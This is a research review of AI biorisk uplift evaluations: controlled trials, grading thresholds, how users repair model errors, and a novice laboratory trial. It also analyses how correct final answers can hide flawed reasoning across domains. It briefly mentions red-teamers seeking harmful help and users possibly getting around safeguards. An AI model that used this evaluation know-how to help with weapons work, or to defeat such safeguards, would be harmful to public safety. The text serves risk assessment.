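In several controlled trials that Anthropic ran before September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with either the internet alone or a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for the other six developers it covers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

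In 2026, Anthropic set a numerical threshold for notable capability in Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and a list of 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The threshold was a group average below 1.8 critical failures, a tenth of the total.

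| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol, and their best attempt had two critical failures. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not reflect a difference between the models.

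An average of 4.3 failures per protocol means that the protocols avoided 76% of the listed failures. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, only 0.7% of protocols would avoid every one. At the threshold average of 1.8, 15% would. The threshold is therefore an early warning, which a group can reach while most of its protocols would still fail. The average also doesn't determine how many protocols are sound, because nine flawless protocols and one with all 18 failures would also average 1.8.

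Anthropic also gives models two long virology tasks that a program scores from 0 to 1. A score above 0.80 counts as notable.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Mythos Preview passed this threshold on both tasks but was far from the threshold for critical failures. The contrast shows that a company can find cause for concern in one kind of score and reassurance in the other. It does not measure how much the two kinds of score would differ on the same work, because the tasks were different.

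A points score can also fall for unimportant reasons. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower scores to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, not to a real loss of ability. A competent reader could fill in many of the missing steps but might not notice an incorrect step.

### Accurate but incomplete answers

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark consists of 1,010 open-ended prompts about planning and carrying out a biological attack. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 experts rated 942 responses from an unnamed open model. They scored accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public separately, each from 0 to 10.

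The researchers used two thresholds, 6 for a cautious evaluator and 8 for a more tolerant one. An accuracy score of 6 means the response is mostly right but has at least one significant error, while 8 allows only minor errors. A completeness score of 6 means the response includes most of the relevant steps but omits several, while 8 means it includes all the essential ones. The row for accuracy and completeness together is calculated from the published figures.

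| Measure | Average score | Responses at 6 or above | Responses at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Accuracy and completeness | – | 39.8% | 10.3% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

At the higher threshold, 63% of the responses were accurate, but only 10% were both accurate and complete. Checking only for false statements would have made the results look far more alarming. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

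The experts also estimated how likely a user would be to accept each response rather than try again or look elsewhere. Their estimates averaged 81 out of 100, even though the average response was missing important steps. If the experts are right, many users would not notice what was missing. The pilot did not observe any users, so these estimates are untested.

An overall percentage can also understate how dangerous a model is. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that gets only 25% of the questions right, but whose correct answers could together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. The benchmark therefore groups its prompts by task.

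### Errors by the graders

Each expert in the pilot received between 200 and 400 responses to grade. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND tried to automate such grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They asked 11 models for step-by-step protocols for common laboratory techniques, and an automatic grader scored the protocols against rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, both older models, did best, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

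Preliminary checks suggested that the grader matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also say that accounting for the order of steps is an unsolved problem in designing the rubrics. For example, a recipe that said to bake the dough before kneading it would get full marks under a rubric that only checks whether each step is present.

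An automatic grader can agree with experts and still be wrong. If both make the same mistake about the procedure, nobody will carry out the plan and discover the error.

A grader who overlooks a critical error makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If graders find only 80% of critical errors and report an average of 1.7, which is below Anthropic's threshold, the true average is about 2.1. A grader who rejects an unusual method that would have worked makes a model look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake for a safety test. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring in an automated DNA-design test may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not function.

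Combining several experts' scores can also hide an error that only one of them noticed. For each response, Ackerman and colleagues took the median score and discarded any score that differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale. This removes careless ratings, and it changed the medians by less than 2%. But suppose three experts rate a response 9, 9 and 4 for accuracy, because only the third noticed a serious error. The median is 9, so the rule discards the 4, which was the only correct rating. When one mistake can ruin a plan, a single low score is worth checking before it is discarded.

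People may also judge their own plans generously. Experts who developed scenarios with Mythos 5 rated those scenarios as largely feasible. In a separate trial by Anthropic, outside experts graded plans written by five three-person teams, and all of the plans had critical gaps when tested closely.

### What a user can repair

A plan with a critical error may still be useful, because the user may notice the error and fix it. As the opening section showed, a plan with 20 steps that are each 95% likely to be right is entirely right only 36% of the time if errors are independent. If the user notices and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole plan is right 82% of the time.

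In general, if p is the chance that the model gets a step right, r is the share of errors that the user repairs, and n is the number of steps:

Chance that the whole plan is right = [p + (1 − p)r]ⁿ

The table gives the results for 20 steps. For illustration, a novice might repair 20% of the errors and an expert 80%.

| Chance that the model gets each step right | No repairs | Novice repairs 20% | Expert repairs 80% |
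|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 44% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% | 96% |

In every row, the same hidden errors stop the novice more often than the expert. The expert ends up with a sound plan about 14 times as often as the novice when using the weakest model, but only slightly more often when using the strongest. Errors in a model's plans therefore give some protection against novices, but that protection shrinks as models improve. They give much less protection against experts, even when the model is weak.

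The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. One misunderstanding can spoil many steps of the same plan, which concentrates the errors in fewer plans and leaves more plans flawless. At the extreme, a model could get every step right in 95% of its plans and every step wrong in the rest, so that its step-level accuracy and its share of sound plans would both be 95%. If every plan instead had exactly one wrong step, step-level accuracy would still be 95%, but no plan would be sound. The share of sound plans could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%, not necessarily 36%.

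Repairs aren't independent either, because someone who misses one error in an unfamiliar subject will probably miss others. If four in five users repaired every error and the rest repaired none, the average chance of a sound plan would be 87% rather than 82%, but the chance for those who repaired none would still be 36%. The errors a model makes most often may also be the hardest to spot, for example because published sources contain the same mistakes.

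If someone repaired 80% of the critical failures in the protocols written with Mythos Preview, the chance of a protocol having none left would rise from 0.7% to 41% under the same assumptions. But an 80% repair rate is too optimistic, because the biologists had presumably fixed the errors they could see, and the remaining ones were probably harder to find.

None of the trials measured r directly. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model's first plans were optimistic, but it readily revised them when challenged. Its mistakes included calculations off by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, people with more expertise benefited more from the model, but non-experts also did better with it than with the internet alone.

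In one exercise, Anthropic paired PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked them to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. In a repeat with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical trade-offs missing from the model's output. General training in biology may be enough to catch many errors. Every team had a trained biologist, so the exercise is weak evidence about novices.

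### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written trials also leave out the laboratory work. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no benefit from Claude, but the procedures were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic therefore helped sponsor a larger study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. All the participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Both groups received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned.

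The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks related to making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the participants had to work out which of the available materials they needed. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

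The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial would probably have missed a real but moderate benefit. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% of participants to about 12%.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

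| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in the third row was significant. The third-row result is weak evidence on its own because the researchers tested several outcomes and, for this one, excluded people who dropped out or missed sessions. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average.

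The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group had more completions on 21 of the 22. These results are weaker evidence than independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that accounted for the sequence, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

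The participants' records suggest why progress did not turn into completed work. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete response, which fits a low value of r. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

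This contrasts sharply with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices using models from the same year scored about five times as high as the other novices on virology questions. Because the participants and tasks differed, comparing the studies cannot show how much of the benefit disappeared in the laboratory. But the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a fivefold improvement on written questions would carry over in full to practical success.

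The models used in the laboratory trial are now old. Participants started with the Claude 4 series, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other OpenAI models. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. None of the Mythos models existed then. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let people do the tasks separately, so mistakes at one stage did not affect the next. Its success rates therefore do not estimate how often novices could complete a real project.

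### Too much alarm and too much comfort

An evaluator can mistake a fluent but flawed plan for evidence of a dangerous ability. In tests of Mythos Preview, most red-teamers (experts who try to get harmful help from a model) reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, but their ratings also reflected a need for substantial outside expertise to close those gaps. One said that the model had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure. Evaluators can guard against overrating a plan by counting its critical errors and by having people who did not write it look for gaps.

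The opposite mistake is to be reassured by errors that a user could fix, or could avoid by trying again or waiting for a better model. If each new plan has an independent 36% chance of being sound, there is a 74% chance that at least one of three will be. The user would still have to work out which one, and retries help much less if the model makes the same mistake every time. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it.

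Anthropic expects better prompting and software around the model to reduce errors such as invented citations and forgotten requirements. In the Mythos Preview trial, however, the model working alone with extra tools had almost as many critical failures as the biologists, 4.0 compared with 4.3. The tools did not solve the problem in that trial, but five such runs are too few to conclude that they never will.

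Recent decisions by AI companies rely partly on their models' remaining flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats it as having reached the company's lower threshold, for known weapons, but not the higher one, for new weapons. One reason is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had listed weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

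OpenAI reports that its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, reached the "High" level for biological and chemical capability but not "Critical". Expert users remain a concern even below "Critical". After testing pre-release OpenAI models, SecureBio said that their strong high-level reasoning could help experts with sophisticated planning, and called this a critical consideration. It was also unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the models' safeguards. The focus on experts makes sense because they can get the most out of a flawed plan.

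A model can save far more work than its predecessor without producing a workable plan. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is an example. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from its system card. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

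Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted to know what score would have shown that it had. He also doubted that these tests would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' typical failures. Anthropic had given one such number for Mythos Preview. It would have considered the higher threshold plausibly within reach if at least a third of the expert red-teamers, and no fewer than three, had rated the model's help as comparable to a world-leading expert's, but none of them did.

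Safeguards can also limit the harm if the evaluators are wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

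## Why the gap differs between domains

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a correct final answer is an adequate training signal in mathematics but not in medicine, finance or science. In medicine, a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning can harm a patient. This distinction mainly concerns the consequences of flawed reasoning, not how often it leads to correct answers. If it also applied to frequency, the gap would be small in mathematics and large in the other fields, but the measurements do not follow that pattern.

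### The measurements on one footing

Grok 3 mini's final-answer score on inequalities was 65.5 percentage points higher than its score when the steps were also checked, and 92% of its correct answers failed the step checks. For Minerva on MATH, the gap was about 2 points, and 8% of correct answers failed. The table gives both measures where they exist.

| Task and model | What counts as the answer | Who graded the steps | A | V or nearest equivalent | Gap (points) | False-positive share | Same problems? |
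|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Minerva (2022) | Number or expression | Researchers | 27.6% | 25% | 2 | 8% | Yes, sampled |
| School word problems, answer-trained model (2022) | Number | Human raters | 76.5% | 61.4% | 15 | 20% | Yes, sampled |
| Olympiad problems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (2025) | Short answer | Graduate students | 80.1% | 39.7% | 40 | 50% | Yes |
| Inequalities, Grok 3 mini (2025) | Constant or symbol | Model judges | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% | Yes |
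| Inequalities, GPT-5 (2025) | Constant or symbol | Model judges | 66.5% | 47.0% | 19.5 | 29% | Yes |
| Contest problems, o3 (2025) | Short answer | Olympiad experts | Just under 90% | 59.5% | About 30 | About a third | Yes |
| Contest mathematics, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Short answer | Model jury and people | 92.3% | 98.2% of proof marks | – | – | No |
| Research mathematics, GPT-5.4 (2026) | Answers to subquestions | Problem authors | 75% | 49% of proofs | – | – | No |
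| Physics, three models (2026) | Exact answer | Physicists and models | 65.0% | 54.9% | 10 | 16% | Yes |
| Linked facts, ChatGPT (2024 study) | Name | Program | 49.9 | 37.1 | 13 | 26% | Yes |
| Checking logic proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Correct or incorrect | Program | 97% | 94% | 3 | 3% | Yes |
| Medical images, GPT-4 with vision (2023) | One of five options | Physicians | 81.6% | 53% | 29 | 36% | Yes |
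| Orthopaedic exam, GPT-5 (2025) | One option | One reviewer | 78.3% | About 75% | About 4 | 4.5% | Yes, sampled |
| Software fixes, five models (2024–25) | Hidden tests pass | Maintainers | – | – | 35 | About 60% | Yes |
| Online shop, GPT-5 (2025) | State of the database | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 21 | 27% | Yes |
| Virology, Mythos Preview (2026) | Every true statement selected | Graders with a rubric | 57.4% | None of 12 protocols | – | – | No |

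The rows marked "No" have no gap because their two scores come from different problems. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks in logic.

In the rows with comparable scores, the false-positive share ranges from 8% to 92% within mathematics and from 3% to about 60% across all the other fields. The chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer (g in the simple model of the gap) is 3% for Minerva, 22% for the physics questions and 70% for Grok 3 mini. Knowing only that a task is mathematical is therefore very little help in predicting its gap.

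### The standard, the model and the grader

The effect of grading strictness is the easiest to isolate, because a researcher can apply two standards to the same solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the source of the physics row, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 multi-step questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap between their final-answer and reasoning scores falls from 10 points under the strictest standard to 0.8 points if only failures of the main argument count.

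One such failure was on a question that asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency moves up or down when a player fits a mute to a violin's bridge. The frequency does move down, so the model's answer of "down" was correct, but the model justified it by a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity.

The physics graders also did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model had not proved it, whereas missing justification was the most common fault on inequalities. Part of the difference between 16% and 92% therefore comes from different grading rules. The physics figure may also be a little low, because the graders knew the reference answer and could have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that matched it.

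Model strength, meaning skill at producing sound solutions, has a similarly large effect on the gap when the problems are fixed. The answer score is a poor guide to this skill. With long output limits, o1 and GPT-5 got almost the same number of right answers on the inequalities, but the false-positive share was 89% for o1 and 29% for GPT-5. On the 32 selected questions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the share ranged from 48% for o4-mini to 14% for GPT-5.

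Different graders can also produce very different results from the same solutions. GPT-5 passed 46 of 200 olympiad solutions, while GPT-4.1 passed 167 of the same 200. What a grader is told about the answer also affects the result. In the physics study, seven model judges read solutions with wrong answers. When the researchers labelled each wrong answer as the certified correct one, the share of solutions in which the judges reported an error fell by 66 percentage points. The judges passed 98 of the 177 cases in which they had previously found the exact first error.

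### Causes that usually come together

The other four causes are harder to separate. Within a single subject, harder problems produce more false positives. In *ProcessBench* (2024), experts found errors in 32.2% of solutions with correct answers to OlympiadBench problems, and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. But harder problems also tend to need more steps and more often leave a model without a sound method. The experiment with chains of invented facts varied only length, but it measured whether a model used its steps, not whether they were sound.

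Another cause is how easily unsound reasoning can lead to the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check reasoning on two tasks. On MATH-500, invalid reasoning behind a right answer was extremely rare. When models had to say which of two responses people preferred, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. The paper attributes this difference to guessing, since a random guess is right half the time on a two-way choice, while mathematics problems have many possible answers. This is plausible, but the reasoning was also tested differently on the two tasks. On the preference task, Gemini measured how similar a model's critique was to a human's, so a sound critique could fail because it gave different reasons.

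The gap can be large even when a problem has many possible answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26% of the correct responses in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The answer to an inequality problem can be any positive constant, but a model can often find the right one by setting all the variables equal.

The number of possible answers doesn't determine whether trial works. In the problem about counting stable graphs, N(3) and N(10,000) are both whole numbers given by the same formula, but only N(3) is easy to find by listing cases. A program graded those answers, so nobody knows how much of the reasoning behind each was sound.

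The effect of asking for a proof is also uncertain, because none of the cases in the table compares the same model on the same problems with and without such a request. A model that wasn't asked to justify every step may have left out work it could have supplied, which a strict grader counts as a failure. The inequality benchmark did ask for rigorous steps, but its results don't show how much each of four factors contributed to the 92%: the answers could be found by trial and error, the problems were originally proof problems, the grading was strict about missing justification, and Grok 3 mini rarely wrote sound proofs.

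### One grading method across several subjects

The most direct evidence would be A and V measured in several subjects with the same models and grading method. Several datasets nearly provide this. For *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 5,975 solutions by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium in seven subjects. Human annotators read every solution with a right answer and accepted it only if the answer followed from the reasoning. The share they accepted is V, but the published summary does not give A alongside it.

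These shares still show how a difference between subjects can arise without any special property of the subjects. The table covers the six subjects with multiple-choice questions. The last two columns are calculated, not measured, and assume that an unsound solution has a 25% chance of reaching the right answer in every subject.

| Subject | V | Gap if g is 25% (points) | False-positive share if g is 25% |
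|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.2% | 21 | 56% |
| Medicine | 31.0% | 17 | 36% |
| Chemistry | 45.0% | 14 | 23% |
| Physics | 47.8% | 13 | 21% |
| Logic | 51.1% | 12 | 19% |
| Biology | 59.6% | 10 | 14% |

These early models were worse at the mathematics questions than at the biology questions. That is the only reason the gap is twice as large in mathematics and the false-positive share is four times as large. A reader who saw only the last two columns might wrongly conclude that lucky answers are inherently more likely in mathematics.

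Pham and colleagues measured something close to g in two domains. In their test set, the text did not support 44% to 49% of the steps on the two sets of Wikipedia questions, compared with 29% to 31% on the two sets of logic questions. But similar shares of flawed solutions, 52% and 47%, still reached the right answer, and chance could explain the difference. The domain seems to have affected how often steps went wrong more than how often a flawed solution succeeded. The way the team selected its test set limits this evidence.

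Grader error also varies by subject. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 graders on human-labelled solutions from four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, averaged 64 out of 100 across these nine fields and scored 83 on a mathematics set. The score combines accuracy on sound solutions with success at locating the first error in flawed ones.

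| Field | Sound solutions in which Gemini 3.8 Flash reported an error | Flawed solutions in which it found the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 39% |
| Biology | 7% | 46% |
| Physics | 12% | 55% |
| Chemistry | 18% | 42% |
| Deductive reasoning | 32% | 37% |

Even if a model got every answer right with perfect reasoning in all five fields, this judge would produce a gap of 5 points in analogical reasoning and 32 points in deductive reasoning.

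The dataset cannot show how the gap differs by subject, because the team balanced the numbers of sound and flawed solutions. Mathematics is not always the easiest subject to grade. *MPBench* (2025) found that step graders were generally weaker in mathematics than in other domains, though it used older models and some artificially inserted errors. Agreement among human graders also varies by subject. The three annotators in LSR-Ben all agreed on 87% of the physics solutions but on only 76% of the biology solutions.

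### Physics and chemistry scores

Science olympiad exams come with official marking schemes, which make reasoning steps easier to grade. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these schemes to score 14 models on 12 physics and chemistry exams. Its model judges had the official solutions and came within one point of olympiad medallists' totals in a check on two exams. For biology, however, it used one exam that a program marks from an answer key.

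Gemini 3 Flash earned 94% on the biology exam and averaged about 86% over the seven physics exams and 78% over the five chemistry exams. Biology may look easiest partly because nobody graded its steps. Scores ranged from 65% to 100% in physics and from 60% to 94% in chemistry, and both ranges are several times as wide as the 8-point difference between the two averages. These scores include partial credit, so they are not V, but they show how much the choice of exam could distort a comparison between subjects.

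Partial credit can also change a comparison between models. In *PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, some problems ask for several quantities, such as a wheel's angular velocity and its energy at two different times. GPT-5.5 passed 50.0% of the problems and GLM-5 45.2%. When each correct part earned credit, GPT-5.5's score rose to 58.3% and GLM-5's fell to 35.1%, because GLM-5 more often reached the final value while missing intermediate ones. The difference between the models grew from 5 points to 23.

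Other science benchmarks grade steps one at a time. *OlympicArena* (2024), an early example, used GPT-4V to score each step from 0 to 1 on 96 problems from several subjects. *Multi-Physics* (2025) reports the average share of steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash judges correct. On science problems with images, *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) found consistently higher step scores when the final answer was right. These are all step-level scores, so none of them can replace V.

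### What remains for the subject to explain

Factors other than subject can explain much of the variation in the table. The gap varied twelvefold with grading strictness on one set of physics solutions, and the false-positive share varied threefold with model strength on one set of inequalities. In the only measured comparison of g across domains, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The differences between domains seem to come mostly from the question formats, standards and graders that researchers in each field tend to use.

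The subject itself may still have a moderate effect, because models make different kinds of errors in different fields. In LSR-Ben, 47% of the errors in chemistry were miscalculations, 44% of those in biology were wrong background knowledge, and 81% to 95% of those in logic were faulty inferences. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. Knowledge errors were among the most common in physics, chemistry and biology, and calculation errors were among the most common in mathematics.

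A miscalculation usually changes a numerical answer, whereas a wrong fact about a cell may not change which of two options the model picks. So g could be lower in chemistry than in biology even with the same format, standard and model. Neither dataset can be used to test this, because the researchers selected which solutions to include.

### An experiment that would tell

Part of the material for a test already exists. *VersaPRM* (2025) drew about 150 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 subjects, including law, chemistry and history. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes solutions to questions from the same source, all by Llama 3.1 8B, with step labels from the 70-billion-parameter version. That holds the format, the solver and the grader constant, but the labels would carry the larger model's own errors, which may differ by subject. A decisive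 experiment would need expert graders and tighter controls:

1. Choose questions in at least five subjects that make sense with or without answer options and need similar numbers of steps.
2. Run several models of different strength on these questions. For each model, keep those it solves soundly about half the time, then collect new solutions. With V equal across subjects, any difference in the gap must come from g or from the graders.
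3. Ask every question in three ways: with ten options, for a short answer, and for an answer with a full justification.
4. Remove the final answer from each solution and have two specialists mark every step. They label each fault as an omission, a repaired slip, a harmless false statement or a failure of the main argument, so that anyone can calculate V under a strict or a lenient standard.
5. Mix in solutions already known to be sound or flawed, to measure the specialists' error rates in each subject and correct for them.

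Researchers would need about 330 unsound solutions from each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a g of 25% in one and 35% in the other. If half of all solutions are unsound, they would need to label about 650 solutions per subject in each format. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that labelling a solution took about 10 minutes, so labelling each set of 650 twice would take roughly 220 hours. At the 90 minutes that experts spent on each olympiad solution in Hard2Verify, it would take nearly 2,000 hours.

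If the gap changed with the format and the standard but not with the subject, the differences between domains would only reflect how researchers test each field. The subject itself would matter if chemistry and biology still differed in every format under the same standard, and researchers could then use the fault labels to check whether the kinds of errors explain the difference.
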